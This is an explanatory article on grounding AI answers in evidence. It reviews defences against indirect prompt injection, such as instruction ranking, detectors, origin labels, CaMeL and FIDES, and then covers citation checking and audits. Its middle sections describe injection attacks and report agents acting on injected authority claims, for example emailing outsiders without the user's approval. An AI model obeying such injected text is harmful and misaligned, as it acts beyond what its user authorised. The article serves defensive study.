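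These were simple attacks on models from 2023. Google later tried a version of this defence on its Gemini models that inserts a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the injected command. That is useful, but it suggests the model hadn't really learned to separate evidence from instructions.

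### Training models to rank instructions

Another approach is to train the model to give some instructions priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed this, and OpenAI now ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. Retrieved text arrives as a tool result, so it ranks lowest.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Start with the set B of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i. Going from the highest rank to the lowest,

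Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, or Bᵢ₋₁ if the intersection is empty

Under the newer rule, the model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher one. Taken literally, this would let the model follow the forum page's instruction to recommend an app, because the recommendation doesn't conflict with anything the company or the employee said. The stricter 2024 version trained models never to follow instructions they found while browsing or using tools. An operator who relies on the newer rule should state explicitly that retrieved text is only evidence.

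Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing only in a given format. An attacking model wrote conflicting messages, tested them on the model in training and revised them. A short program then checked whether the trained model's response obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise score well.

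The average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model's success rate in resisting human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. These tests cover conflicts between instructions in general, not only retrieved text. Performance on hard science questions didn't change, but the model's win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. That decline seems acceptable given the gain in robustness, although an 11.8% failure rate against human testers is still far too high for an assistant that can make payments.

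Training a model to resist injections can also make it less likely to report them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. They gave it and the original model 4,300 human-written injections hidden in harmless emails, and asked both models to summarise the emails and report suspicious content. Neither model followed the injected instructions to send a message, but the original reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. Ignoring an attack without reporting it protects the employee who asked the question, but the operator doesn't learn that someone is attacking the company.

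### Detectors and the base rate

A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model, that examines each passage and raises an alarm if it finds an injection. Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, and the detector catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 pages, it will on average catch 0.99 hostile pages and flag about 100 harmless ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

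0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.98%

so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Nobody will read 100 reports to find one attack, and staff who try will soon start dismissing them.

If the service dropped every flagged page without asking anyone, a question that retrieves ten passages would have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of losing at least one harmless passage. For the mileage question, the lost passage might be the tax authority's page. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last 1% of attacks. With one false alarm per 10,000 harmless pages, about half of all alarms would be real. About half would also be real if the operator kept the original detector but used it only on sources where one page in 100 is hostile, which might include open forums.

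Detectors vary widely in how many injections they miss. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard missed between 28% and 54%, depending on the dataset, while another detector, DataSentinel, missed at most 2.3%. Detectors also do poorly on attacks that resemble ordinary text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed that the assistant had authority to act that the user hadn't granted. Two versions of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The test was hard because the detectors saw only the email and not what the user had authorised, but most detectors that scan web pages have the same limitation.

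A detector can also do more harm than the attacks it stops. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the detector PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model. Without the detector, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. That drop might be acceptable for an assistant that pays suppliers, but not for one that only looks up mileage rates.

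### Building origin into the model

Zhang and colleagues try to fix the attention formula itself. The application gives every token one of four labels, or rings: 0 for the operator, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and trusted data, and 3 for untrusted outside text. The model adds a learned vector for the ring to each token, and a learned number B to each attention score:

score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

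Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the rings of the two tokens. B starts at zero for most pairs but is strongly negative when a token in ring 1 or 2 attends to one in ring 3. Attention weights depend on the exponential of the score, so a B of −5 would reduce an untrusted token's weight, relative to the others, to less than 1% of its former value. An attacker who changes the words on a page cannot change the ring the application assigns to them.

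They first trained models on ordinary tasks with the labels in place, then on examples with injections. This table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B on four datasets. The model had trained on examples similar to those in SEP, but not on examples similar to those in the other three.

| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
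| Symbols around the text | 11.7 | 9.0 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| SecAlign's training | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Same training, no origin labels | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Training with origin labels | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the training, but the labels helped with unfamiliar attacks. The finished model had come to depend on B, and when the researchers set B to zero, attacks on the DataSentinel dataset succeeded 89.7% of the time. Attacks designed with full access to the model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about half for the original model. When a judge compared general answers, it preferred the new Llama model's 48.8% of the time, close to an even split, but the new Mistral 7B model's only 42.7% of the time.

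As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the method suppresses everything in ring 3, including facts, which is a serious drawback for grounding. If the tax authority's page is in ring 3, the model can barely use the 0.64. If the page is in ring 2, an instruction slipped into it has the same ring as the employee's question. In the training examples, only the injected sentence was in ring 3, while the text around it was in ring 2. A real service can identify which page a sentence came from but not which sentence is the attack, so the near-zero rates may not hold for ordinary web pages. The researchers suggest using more rings, or combining milder suppression with a detector.

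The tests also covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method requires changing the model, so a company that rents a model from a vendor would have to wait for the vendor to adopt it.

### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, the reader, extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes the reader's results from step to step without showing them to the planner.

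For the mileage question, the program would search for the official rate, have the reader extract the number, do the same for the cap in the travel policy, and return the smaller of the two. If the search also finds the forum page, its instruction reaches only the reader, which can't open a mailbox or add a step to the program. The worst the instruction can do here is make the reader return a wrong number. The service still needs trust labels for that case, because CaMeL protects the plan but doesn't check whether the evidence is true.

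A wrong value can also make the assistant do the wrong thing. If the employee asks the assistant to send her mileage figures to a client whose address is in an email thread, an attacker could get the reader to return a different address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's policies and can refuse to send anything to an address from an untrusted email.

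*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without these checks, and in one group of tests 138 of 141 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer tasks.

Other researchers have found a similar loss of useful work on *AgentDojo* (2024), a standard test with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full test. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of the protection in its runs came from tasks being left unfinished. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL usually retrieved the information and then stopped before doing what the user had asked. Both papers present rival systems, and better planning models would probably finish more tasks. Still, a low rate of successful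 attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how much useful work the system did.

Part of the difficulty is that the planner must write its program before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to describe every tool's output format in full, which it calls a modest, one-time job. CaMeL also uses more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

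Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and tests it against rules such as "never send money to a recipient taken from untrusted text". If the plan breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of the violation and can try again before any searches are run. The check treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

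### Rules on tool calls

FIDES, the Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planner see some results but tracks a label for everything the planner has read. FIDES enforces two main rules. The assistant may take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it. It may send data through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

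FIDES keeps untrusted results in variables, so the planner receives a name like "result 1" instead of the text of the forum page. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a separate model answer a question about it in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so an operator can let the planner act on a yes or no from an untrusted page but not on free text. A mileage rate below 2.00 with two decimal places has 200 possible values, or less than eight bits, so it is nearly as safe in this respect.

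The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases they considered misjudged.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
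| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The rules stopped all the attacks, and hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the rules had prevented. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules exist to prevent. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems were left with the same few problem cases, including a payment directed by a document, and calls this the "semantic limit" of such defences. If a user tells an agent to obey a document, the document's instructions have the user's authority, regardless of who wrote them.

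There are two reasons to be careful with the zero. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the test used it, but a real operator has to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will come from. They also didn't count attacks that changed only the text of an answer. That is sensible for an agent with a bank account, but a grounding service's whole product is the answer, so an injection that removes the cap from it does real damage without any forbidden tool call.

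### What the grounding service can do

A grounding service can remove text that a human reader wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background, comments in a page's code and invisible characters. The simplest rule is to extract only what a browser would display, but this also removes useful hidden text, such as descriptions of images for blind readers or older mileage rates in a folded section. The service should keep the original page so that an investigator can see what it removed. This step won't catch the forum page's instruction if it is in plain view.

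The service can also label and mark each passage, or rewrite it. Shkolnikov's system reduces outside text to plain facts and labels it. With this system, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model resisted 94% of attacks, up from 27%, but the quality of its answers fell by about 4%. When testers adapted their attacks, the model resisted 87% of them. Rewriting suits background information better than evidence, because a lost condition or a changed word may alter the meaning of a rule.

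For predictable questions, the service can return typed data instead of a passage. The mileage packet could contain a rate, a currency, a vehicle type and a start date, and the service would reject anything that didn't fit. The answering model would never read the web page. This is probably the best protection a service can offer without the application's help, but it works only when someone has decided in advance which fields matter. If the rate applied only to the first 10,000 kilometres and there was no field for that limit, the packet would omit it.

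The service also has to prevent misuse of its own tools. A function that fetches any page by its address can leak data, because the model could include private text in the address. The service can restrict the function to addresses that its own search returned or that the user supplied.

### What only the application can do

The service can't control what happens after it hands over the evidence. Only the application can decide which tools the model has. The mileage assistant only needs to search and answer, so it shouldn't be able to send mail or change files, even if those abilities would sometimes be useful. A company that wants both web search and sending mail could run two assistants and let only the one without web access send mail.

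The application can also refuse to load images on the employee's screen and permit links only to the exact addresses in the evidence packets. This would block the kind of route that EchoLeak used to send data out. A list of permitted domains is weaker, because an attacker may find a page on one of those domains that forwards data elsewhere.

Before an important action, the application can ask the employee to confirm it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* warns that frequent requests lead to fatigue, and people who confirm 30 harmless actions a day will probably confirm the harmful one too. It is better to ask rarely and show the details, such as the full address of an email's recipient.

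### How often attacks succeed on recent models

Published success rates are hard to compare, and the choice of test can affect them more than the choice of model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, and concludes that they show a partial reduction in risk, not a general solution.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant permission to read a user's mail but not to send any. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, emails falsely claiming that the assistant had authority to reply succeeded 0.67% of the time. The researchers then let an attacking model revise its emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with up to 45 tries per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best of those emails, without further changes, also worked on other models:

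| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% |

The attacker knew the assistant's instructions and had many attempts, so these figures don't estimate what happens in an ordinary mailbox. But they show that 0.67% was a poor estimate of the risk from a determined attacker. Testers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. When a vendor quotes a low rate, a buyer should ask whether the attacks were fixed in advance.

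The risk also depends on how much the user leaves to the assistant. AutoDojo grouped banking tasks by how open they were. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open tasks and 13.9% on the fully specified ones. "What is the official rate for 3 March?" is therefore a safer request than "sort out my mileage claim".

Clear limits from the user also help. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and one that she hadn't, which was to write to someone outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user had said that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

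### Will agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that no improvement in separating instructions from data will fully solve the problem. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email may contain no hidden command, but the agent still has to determine whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores all outside claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

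Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by giving the agent false information about one of them, such as a false sender or a false approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

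The formal argument compares two situations. In one, the department head has approved the refund. In the other, an attacker has made up the approval, and nothing the agent can check contradicts it. The agent observes exactly the same thing in both, so it must act with the same probability p in both. Therefore

share of attacks carried out + share of genuine requests blocked = p + (1 − p) = 1

If an agent has no information that distinguishes an attack from a genuine request, it can limit itself to carrying out 10% of the attacks only by also blocking 90% of the genuine requests. This is true even of a more intelligent model.

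Some choices of p are still better than others. If one in 100 such emails is fraudulent, acting on all of them does less harm than blocking all of them only if a fraud is less than 99 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked request. It is clearly better to act on requests for a copy of the public mileage rates and to block requests to change a supplier's bank details.

One reply is to let the agent check more, for example by looking up the approval in the finance department's system, verifying the sender's signature or asking the user. The two situations then look different, and the proof no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and state that their theorem doesn't establish that indistinguishable situations will always exist. But they argue that each method of checking covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent new ones. That is true, but a company can restrict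 the agent to actions whose conditions it can check.

Shkolnikov's design goes further in this direction by having code outside the model authorise every action. He proves that no text from a less trusted source can change what that code decides, so an approval in an email never authorises a refund, even if it is genuine. In the terms of the May argument, this design accepts that it will block genuine requests. That matters little if the department head can approve the refund with one click in another system, but a lot if the company does all its business by email. The proof also covers only actions, not what the model writes, and Shkolnikov's measured rates show that injected text sometimes affects the writing.

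The argument is convincing for agents that must act on claims they can't check, but "always" is too strong for agents in general. The argument is weaker for grounding, because an assistant can look up a mileage rate without accepting anyone's authority to act. An attacker has very little to gain from an assistant that has no tools except search, gets typed data from the tax authority and has no outgoing links, although an injected sentence may still distort the answer.

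## Checking the answer against the evidence

Even with the right two packets and no interference from the forum page, the model can write a wrong answer. It might write "Under the travel policy, the rate is 0.64" and link to the policy. The figure is real and the link works, but 0.64 is not the policy's rate, and the employee would claim 6.00 too much for her 300 kilometres. To catch such errors, a grounding service compares each claim in the draft with the passages, ideally before anyone reads the draft.

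### What support means

A passage supports a claim if a fair reading of the passage establishes it. For example, the tax authority's "0.64 per kilometre from 1 January" supports the claim that the official rate in February was 0.64, although it doesn't mention February. It doesn't support the claim that the rate has never been higher.

A source can support a false claim. The blog post fully supports the claim that the rate is 0.60, which is false for 3 March, so the service still needs the date and trust tests to catch the error.

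A source can also be relevant to a claim without supporting it. The tax authority's page is highly relevant to what the company pays, but it doesn't establish the amount. Similarity scores can't show support either, because they barely distinguish one figure from another.

The presence of a citation is the weakest evidence that a claim is supported. A model can write a citation as easily as any other text, and the cited page may not exist or may not support the claim. Only a missing page is easy to catch automatically, by following the link.

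### Which text the model used

Readers usually take a citation to mean that the source supports the claim. An engineer tracing an error needs to know which text caused it, and the citation may not show that. If a model's training text included the January rate, the model could write 0.64 from its weights and then link to the tax authority's page, which it hardly used. The employee can rely on that link because the page supports the figure. But when the page changes to 0.66 next January, the model may keep writing 0.64 and linking to the page.

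*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a retrieval-augmented model. They found that whether the model attaches a citation can be separated from whether its statement came from the cited passage.

Some systems add all their citations after the model has written the answer. Another program takes each sentence, searches for a passage that matches it and attaches a link. This works with any model and may find a better source than the one the model read. But a search for a claim tends to find pages that agree with it. If the model wrote 0.60 from its training, a search for "0.60 per kilometre" will find the blog post, and the wrong answer will get a citation. It is safer to search for the question again ("official rate on 3 March") and check the draft against the result.

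An operator can test whether the model used a passage by changing it. For example, the operator can replace 0.64 with an invented 0.71 in a copy of the tax authority's page and ask the question again. If the answer still gives 0.64, the model didn't take the figure from the page. The test needs an extra run for every passage, so it suits occasional audits better than everyday use.

Citations can also leave out pages that mattered. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared claims in agents' answers with the pages their searches had returned. The cited pages supported most of the claims with any support. But for a substantial fraction, the supporting page was cited elsewhere in the answer, and for others it was a search result that the answer never cited. Some claims had no support in any of these pages and may have come from the models' training. *From Prompt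 to Recommendation* (2026) similarly warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer:

recall = claims that their citations support / all claims

precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose the assistant's answer to the mileage question includes these four claims, with five citations:

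| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The official rate has been 0.64 since 1 January | Tax authority's page | Yes |
| Same claim | Blog post | No, it gives 0.60 |
| The company pays the official rate up to a cap of 0.62 | Travel policy, version 4 | Yes |
| Version 4 took effect on 1 February | Travel policy, version 4 | Yes |
| Employees must claim within 30 days | Forum page | No, it mentions no deadline |

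The citations support three of the four claims, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Three of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60. The first claim counts towards recall even though the blog post doesn't support it, because the tax authority's page is enough to establish it.

A system can raise one measure while lowering the other. If it attached all four sources to all four claims, it would have 16 citations. Recall would still be 0.75, but precision would fall to 3/16, or 0.19. A reader checking the answer would have to open four pages for each claim, so low precision is worse for that reader. Low recall is worse for a reader who trusts the answer without checking it.

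Neither measure shows whether the answer is useful. "The official rate has been 0.64 since 1 January", with a link to the tax authority, scores 1.00 on both but doesn't tell the employee what her company pays. The measures also count every claim equally, although an invented deadline could cost her the whole payment and a wrong version date would cost her nothing.

Claims that depend on several sources need a special rule. Suppose the answer adds, "The company therefore owes you 0.62 per kilometre," and cites both the tax authority's page and the policy. Neither source establishes this alone, so a scorer that tests each citation separately would give a correctly cited sentence a precision of zero. A fairer scorer tests the citations together, then removes each in turn. It counts a citation as useful if the remaining sources no longer support the claim, which is true of both citations here.

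### How a checker works

A claim checker first splits the answer into small claims that it can test separately. For example, the sentence "The official rate rose to 0.64 in January, but the company caps it at 0.62, so you'll get 186 for the trip" contains at least four claims: the new rate, the increase from the old rate, the cap and the payment. The checker also has to replace "it" with "the official rate", because "the company caps it" can't be tested alone. It must keep numbers, dates and names unchanged when it splits the answer.

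The checker then chooses a passage for each claim and gives both to a model trained for natural language inference. This model classifies the pair as entailment (the passage establishes the claim), contradiction (it establishes the opposite) or neutral (it does neither). Some checkers prompt a general language model instead. In either case, the operator has to decide what level of certainty to require before the checker accepts a claim.

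The final 0.62 is hard for any checker to verify because it follows only from the two sources together. A checker that tests one passage at a time should reject this correct answer. A less rigorous one may accept it on the policy alone because the policy contains that figure. Giving the checker both passages helps, but models have been bad at detecting when a set of evidence is incomplete, as Cheng and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

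Arithmetic causes a similar problem. The payment of 186 is in neither source because it was calculated by multiplying 300 by 0.62. A checker that searches the sources for the number won't find it, and one that relies on a language model may accept a wrong calculation. It is better to recalculate the result with an ordinary program, so that the checker only has to confirm the distance, the official rate, the cap and the rule for combining them.

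Omitted conditions are the hardest failure to catch. If the tax authority limits the 0.64 to the first 10,000 kilometres a year, "the official rate is 0.64" is broader than the passage and deserves only partial credit. But if the service cut the passage before the condition, the checker can't detect the omission. And if an answer leaves out a requirement to submit receipts, it may contain no false claim for the checker to test. The World Economic Forum's *How organizations can publish knowledge that AI can use responsibly* (2026) gives the example of a summary that reports a study's result accurately but omits the population to which it applies. A service can reduce this risk by also listing the conditions in the passages and checking whether each one would change the answer for this employee.

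A model can also check its own work with some success. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined claims that an existing paper closely matched a new research question. When the researchers supplied the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. In this small sample, the systems' own checks rejected 21 of those 26 but also wrongly rejected 3 of the 12 correct claims.

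### ProvenanceGuard

Most checkers pool the evidence and test whether any of it supports a claim. Such a checker could pass "Under the travel policy, the rate is 0.64" because the tax authority's page contains that figure. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this misattribution cross-source conflation. Its example is the answer "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." A patient's chart can't support that claim about the drug, though a research abstract might.

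ProvenanceGuard, which they developed at Multiverse Computing and released in June 2026, checks the answers of agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol. It keeps the output of each source separate and works through these steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims and keeps any source that the answer names.
2. It compares each claim's embedding with the average embedding of each source's text, and picks the closest source.
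3. An inference model tests whether that source supports the claim. Other checks compare the wording and reject a claim if one of its numbers, dates or identifiers is missing from the evidence.
4. A classifier made of 400 decision trees combines these signals into a probability of support. The claim passes at 0.65 or above.
5. It compares the source it picked with the one that the answer names or implies.

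If any claim fails, the system blocks the whole answer and tries to repair it. The system looks for one source per claim, which is a weakness for the mileage question because the final figure of 0.62 depends on two.

The researchers collected 281 traces from a medical agent, each recording a question, the tools the agent used, everything the tools returned and the final answer. The agent drew on medical literature and patient records, and the patient data were synthetic or had identifying details removed. The researchers obtained 2,325 claims from 266 of the traces, and a language model helped to label the claims. They kept 40 traces with 361 claims for the final test, and human experts verified the labels of those claims.

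The main measure, block F1, combines block precision, the share of blocked claims that were bad, with block recall, the share of bad claims that the system blocked.

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Block precision | Block recall | Block F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 0.673 | 0.993 | 0.802 |
| MiniCheck | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.783 |
| RAGAS Faithfulness | 0.660 | 0.892 | 0.758 |
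| AlignScore | 0.510 | 0.942 | 0.662 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.433 | 0.439 | 0.436 |

ProvenanceGuard's lead over MiniCheck isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.26). With only 40 traces, the 95% interval for ProvenanceGuard's score runs from 0.664 to 0.900. For comparison, blocking every claim would give an F1 of about 0.56.

ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 bad claims but also 67 of the 222 good ones. Blocking that many good claims is a serious problem when one blocked claim blocks the whole answer. If the errors were independent, an answer with five good claims would pass only about 17% of the time. They probably aren't independent, but long answers will still be wrongly blocked most often.

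The system blocked 173 of the 281 full answers, and the repair step produced a passing version of each blocked answer. In 144 cases, however, it did so by replacing the remaining unverified content with a cautious response that made no claim. The same checker that blocked the answers also judged the repairs, so the 100% pass rate is weak evidence that the repaired answers were good.

### What checking the named source adds

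ProvenanceGuard's advantage over the other checkers is that it identifies a source for each claim. It picked the right one for 85.8% of the 260 claims whose correct source the researchers had identified. Each of those claims had at most two possible sources, so random guessing would have been right at least half the time.

Similar sources were much harder to tell apart. In a second test, built from 59 questions with many similar candidate sources, block F1 was 0.846 but source accuracy fell to 50.3%. Source accuracy was only 39.2% for claims where another patient's chart covered the same topic. A company index with versions 3 and 4 of a travel policy would probably cause the same confusion.

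Alvarez and colleagues also deliberately attributed one fact to the wrong kind of source in each of 50 cases. ProvenanceGuard caught all 50, but these were obvious, undisguised swaps between patient records and medical literature. The ordinary traces can't show how often agents make this error on their own, because each contained only one kind of source.

Even so, checking the named source seems worthwhile, because the name affects what a reader does. An employee who reads that the travel policy pays 0.64 will claim that amount, but if she reads that 0.64 is the official rate, she knows that her company may pay less. A service also needs the named source to apply trust labels that depend on the subject. Unless it identifies the passage that supports a claim about the company's rules, it can't check whether the claim came from the finance department.

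### Audits of live systems

In an influential early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had human judges check answers from four systems that are now obsolete: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied (precision). Both measures are as defined above, but with sentences in place of claims.

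In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Across 1,600 queries, the tools answered more than 60% incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 worst, with 94%. The test measured how well the tools trace quotations, which is different from supporting a claim, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary answer is wrong.

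The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used more ordinary questions about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were more common than major accuracy problems, affecting 31% of answers compared with 20%.

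In another 2025 study, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Wu and colleagues automated the comparison of claims with sources. Between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The first figure is higher because a single unsupported statement counts against the whole response.

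Citation scores for research agents, which search many pages and write long reports, vary by test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

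*OpenBioRQ* (2026) shows how much the success rate of citations depends on how support is defined. Agents built on three models answered unsolved biomedical questions, and their answers contained 4,649 citations to existing papers. A judge model rated 37.4% of these as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as citing the wrong paper. The success rate is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support also counts. A second judge model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so automated audits also have a sizeable margin of error.

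Longer research doesn't necessarily make a model's citations more reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and measured separately whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were on topic, and whether the pages supported the facts. When models searched more deeply, the pages supported the facts less often, but link function and relevance stayed about the same. An operator that monitors only broken links and relevance would miss the decline.

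These audits differ too much to show a trend, but they suggest that citing a source that supports the claim is harder than producing a real link. They also suggest that a service that reports a single figure for "citation accuracy" should state how it treats partial support.

### Google's account of its own links

Google's search engine gives AI answers in features called AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Google's guide, *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, the search engine retrieves pages, other systems review the specific information in them, and the answer appears with prominent links. Google also says it designed AI Overviews to show information that high-quality web results support. It tries to limit them in "data voids", its term for searches with little good material.

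Limiting answers in data voids is a sensible form of declining to answer. But retrieved pages are reviewed before or during writing, and good pages don't guarantee that the finished sentence matches them. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* tells website owners how Google checks its responses and links, and what they can do if an answer misattributes their content. This is useful because publishers can recognise claims they never made, but they can act only after the answer has appeared.

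### Uruguay's energy data

A 2026 pilot in Uruguay produced a clear example of an unsupported claim beside a good source. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2026), which promotes open data, worked with AGESIC, the government's digital agency, to connect an AI assistant to the National Energy Balance, a set of official figures on the country's energy imports, generation and capacity. The aim was to let people ask ordinary questions and trace the answers to the underlying data.

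When someone asked about changes in the figures, the assistant attributed them partly to "climate factors", although the dataset contained no climate data. The explanation was plausible, since a dry year reduces what dams can generate, but nothing in the evidence established it.

Because the numbers in the same answer could be correct, a citation to the dataset would have made the error harder to notice, and a checker that tested the whole answer might have passed it. Testing each claim separately should catch the error, since the data neither support nor contradict the stated cause. As the World Economic Forum article points out, an organisation can be the authority on a statistic without being the final authority on why it changed. In the mileage case, the equivalent error would be to give the new rate of 0.64 correctly and add that it rose because of fuel prices.

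In the pilot, people who knew the data found such errors by reviewing answers. The team used the review to improve the descriptions the model receives of what each figure means, what period it covers and what it can't show. It tested the system with questions that people already ask the agencies, and found these far more useful than a generic benchmark. The article proposes that publishers release similar questions alongside their data, with notes on what the evidence can't establish. Developers would still need other questions, because a system could learn to handle the published ones.

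The pilot shows that the problem occurs with official data and a direct connection. The Open Knowledge Foundation gives no error rate, and ordinary users hadn't yet tested the system at the time of its June report.

### When to decline

If the evidence doesn't establish an answer, the service should decline to give one, which researchers call abstention. The response can usually still include what the evidence does support. If the service can't find the travel policy, the assistant can write, "The official rate was 0.64 on 3 March, but I couldn't find your company's policy, so I can't tell you what it pays." The employee then has the correct official rate and knows to look for the policy.

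*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes two reasons to decline. A model may be likely to get an answerable question wrong, or the question may have no answer, for example because it assumes something false. Usually, a model declines when its measured uncertainty about its answer exceeds some threshold. The paper finds that this method doesn't capture unanswerable questions, which need a different signal. If the employee asks for the company's rate for private aircraft and the policy covers only cars, a model could be very confident in 0.62 and still be wrong to give it.

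A grounding service can also check directly for missing evidence. For the mileage question, it needs the official rate on the day of the trip, the cap on that day and the rule that combines them. If it has no acceptable passage for one of these, it should search again. If it still finds none, it should decline to answer the part that depends on the missing evidence.

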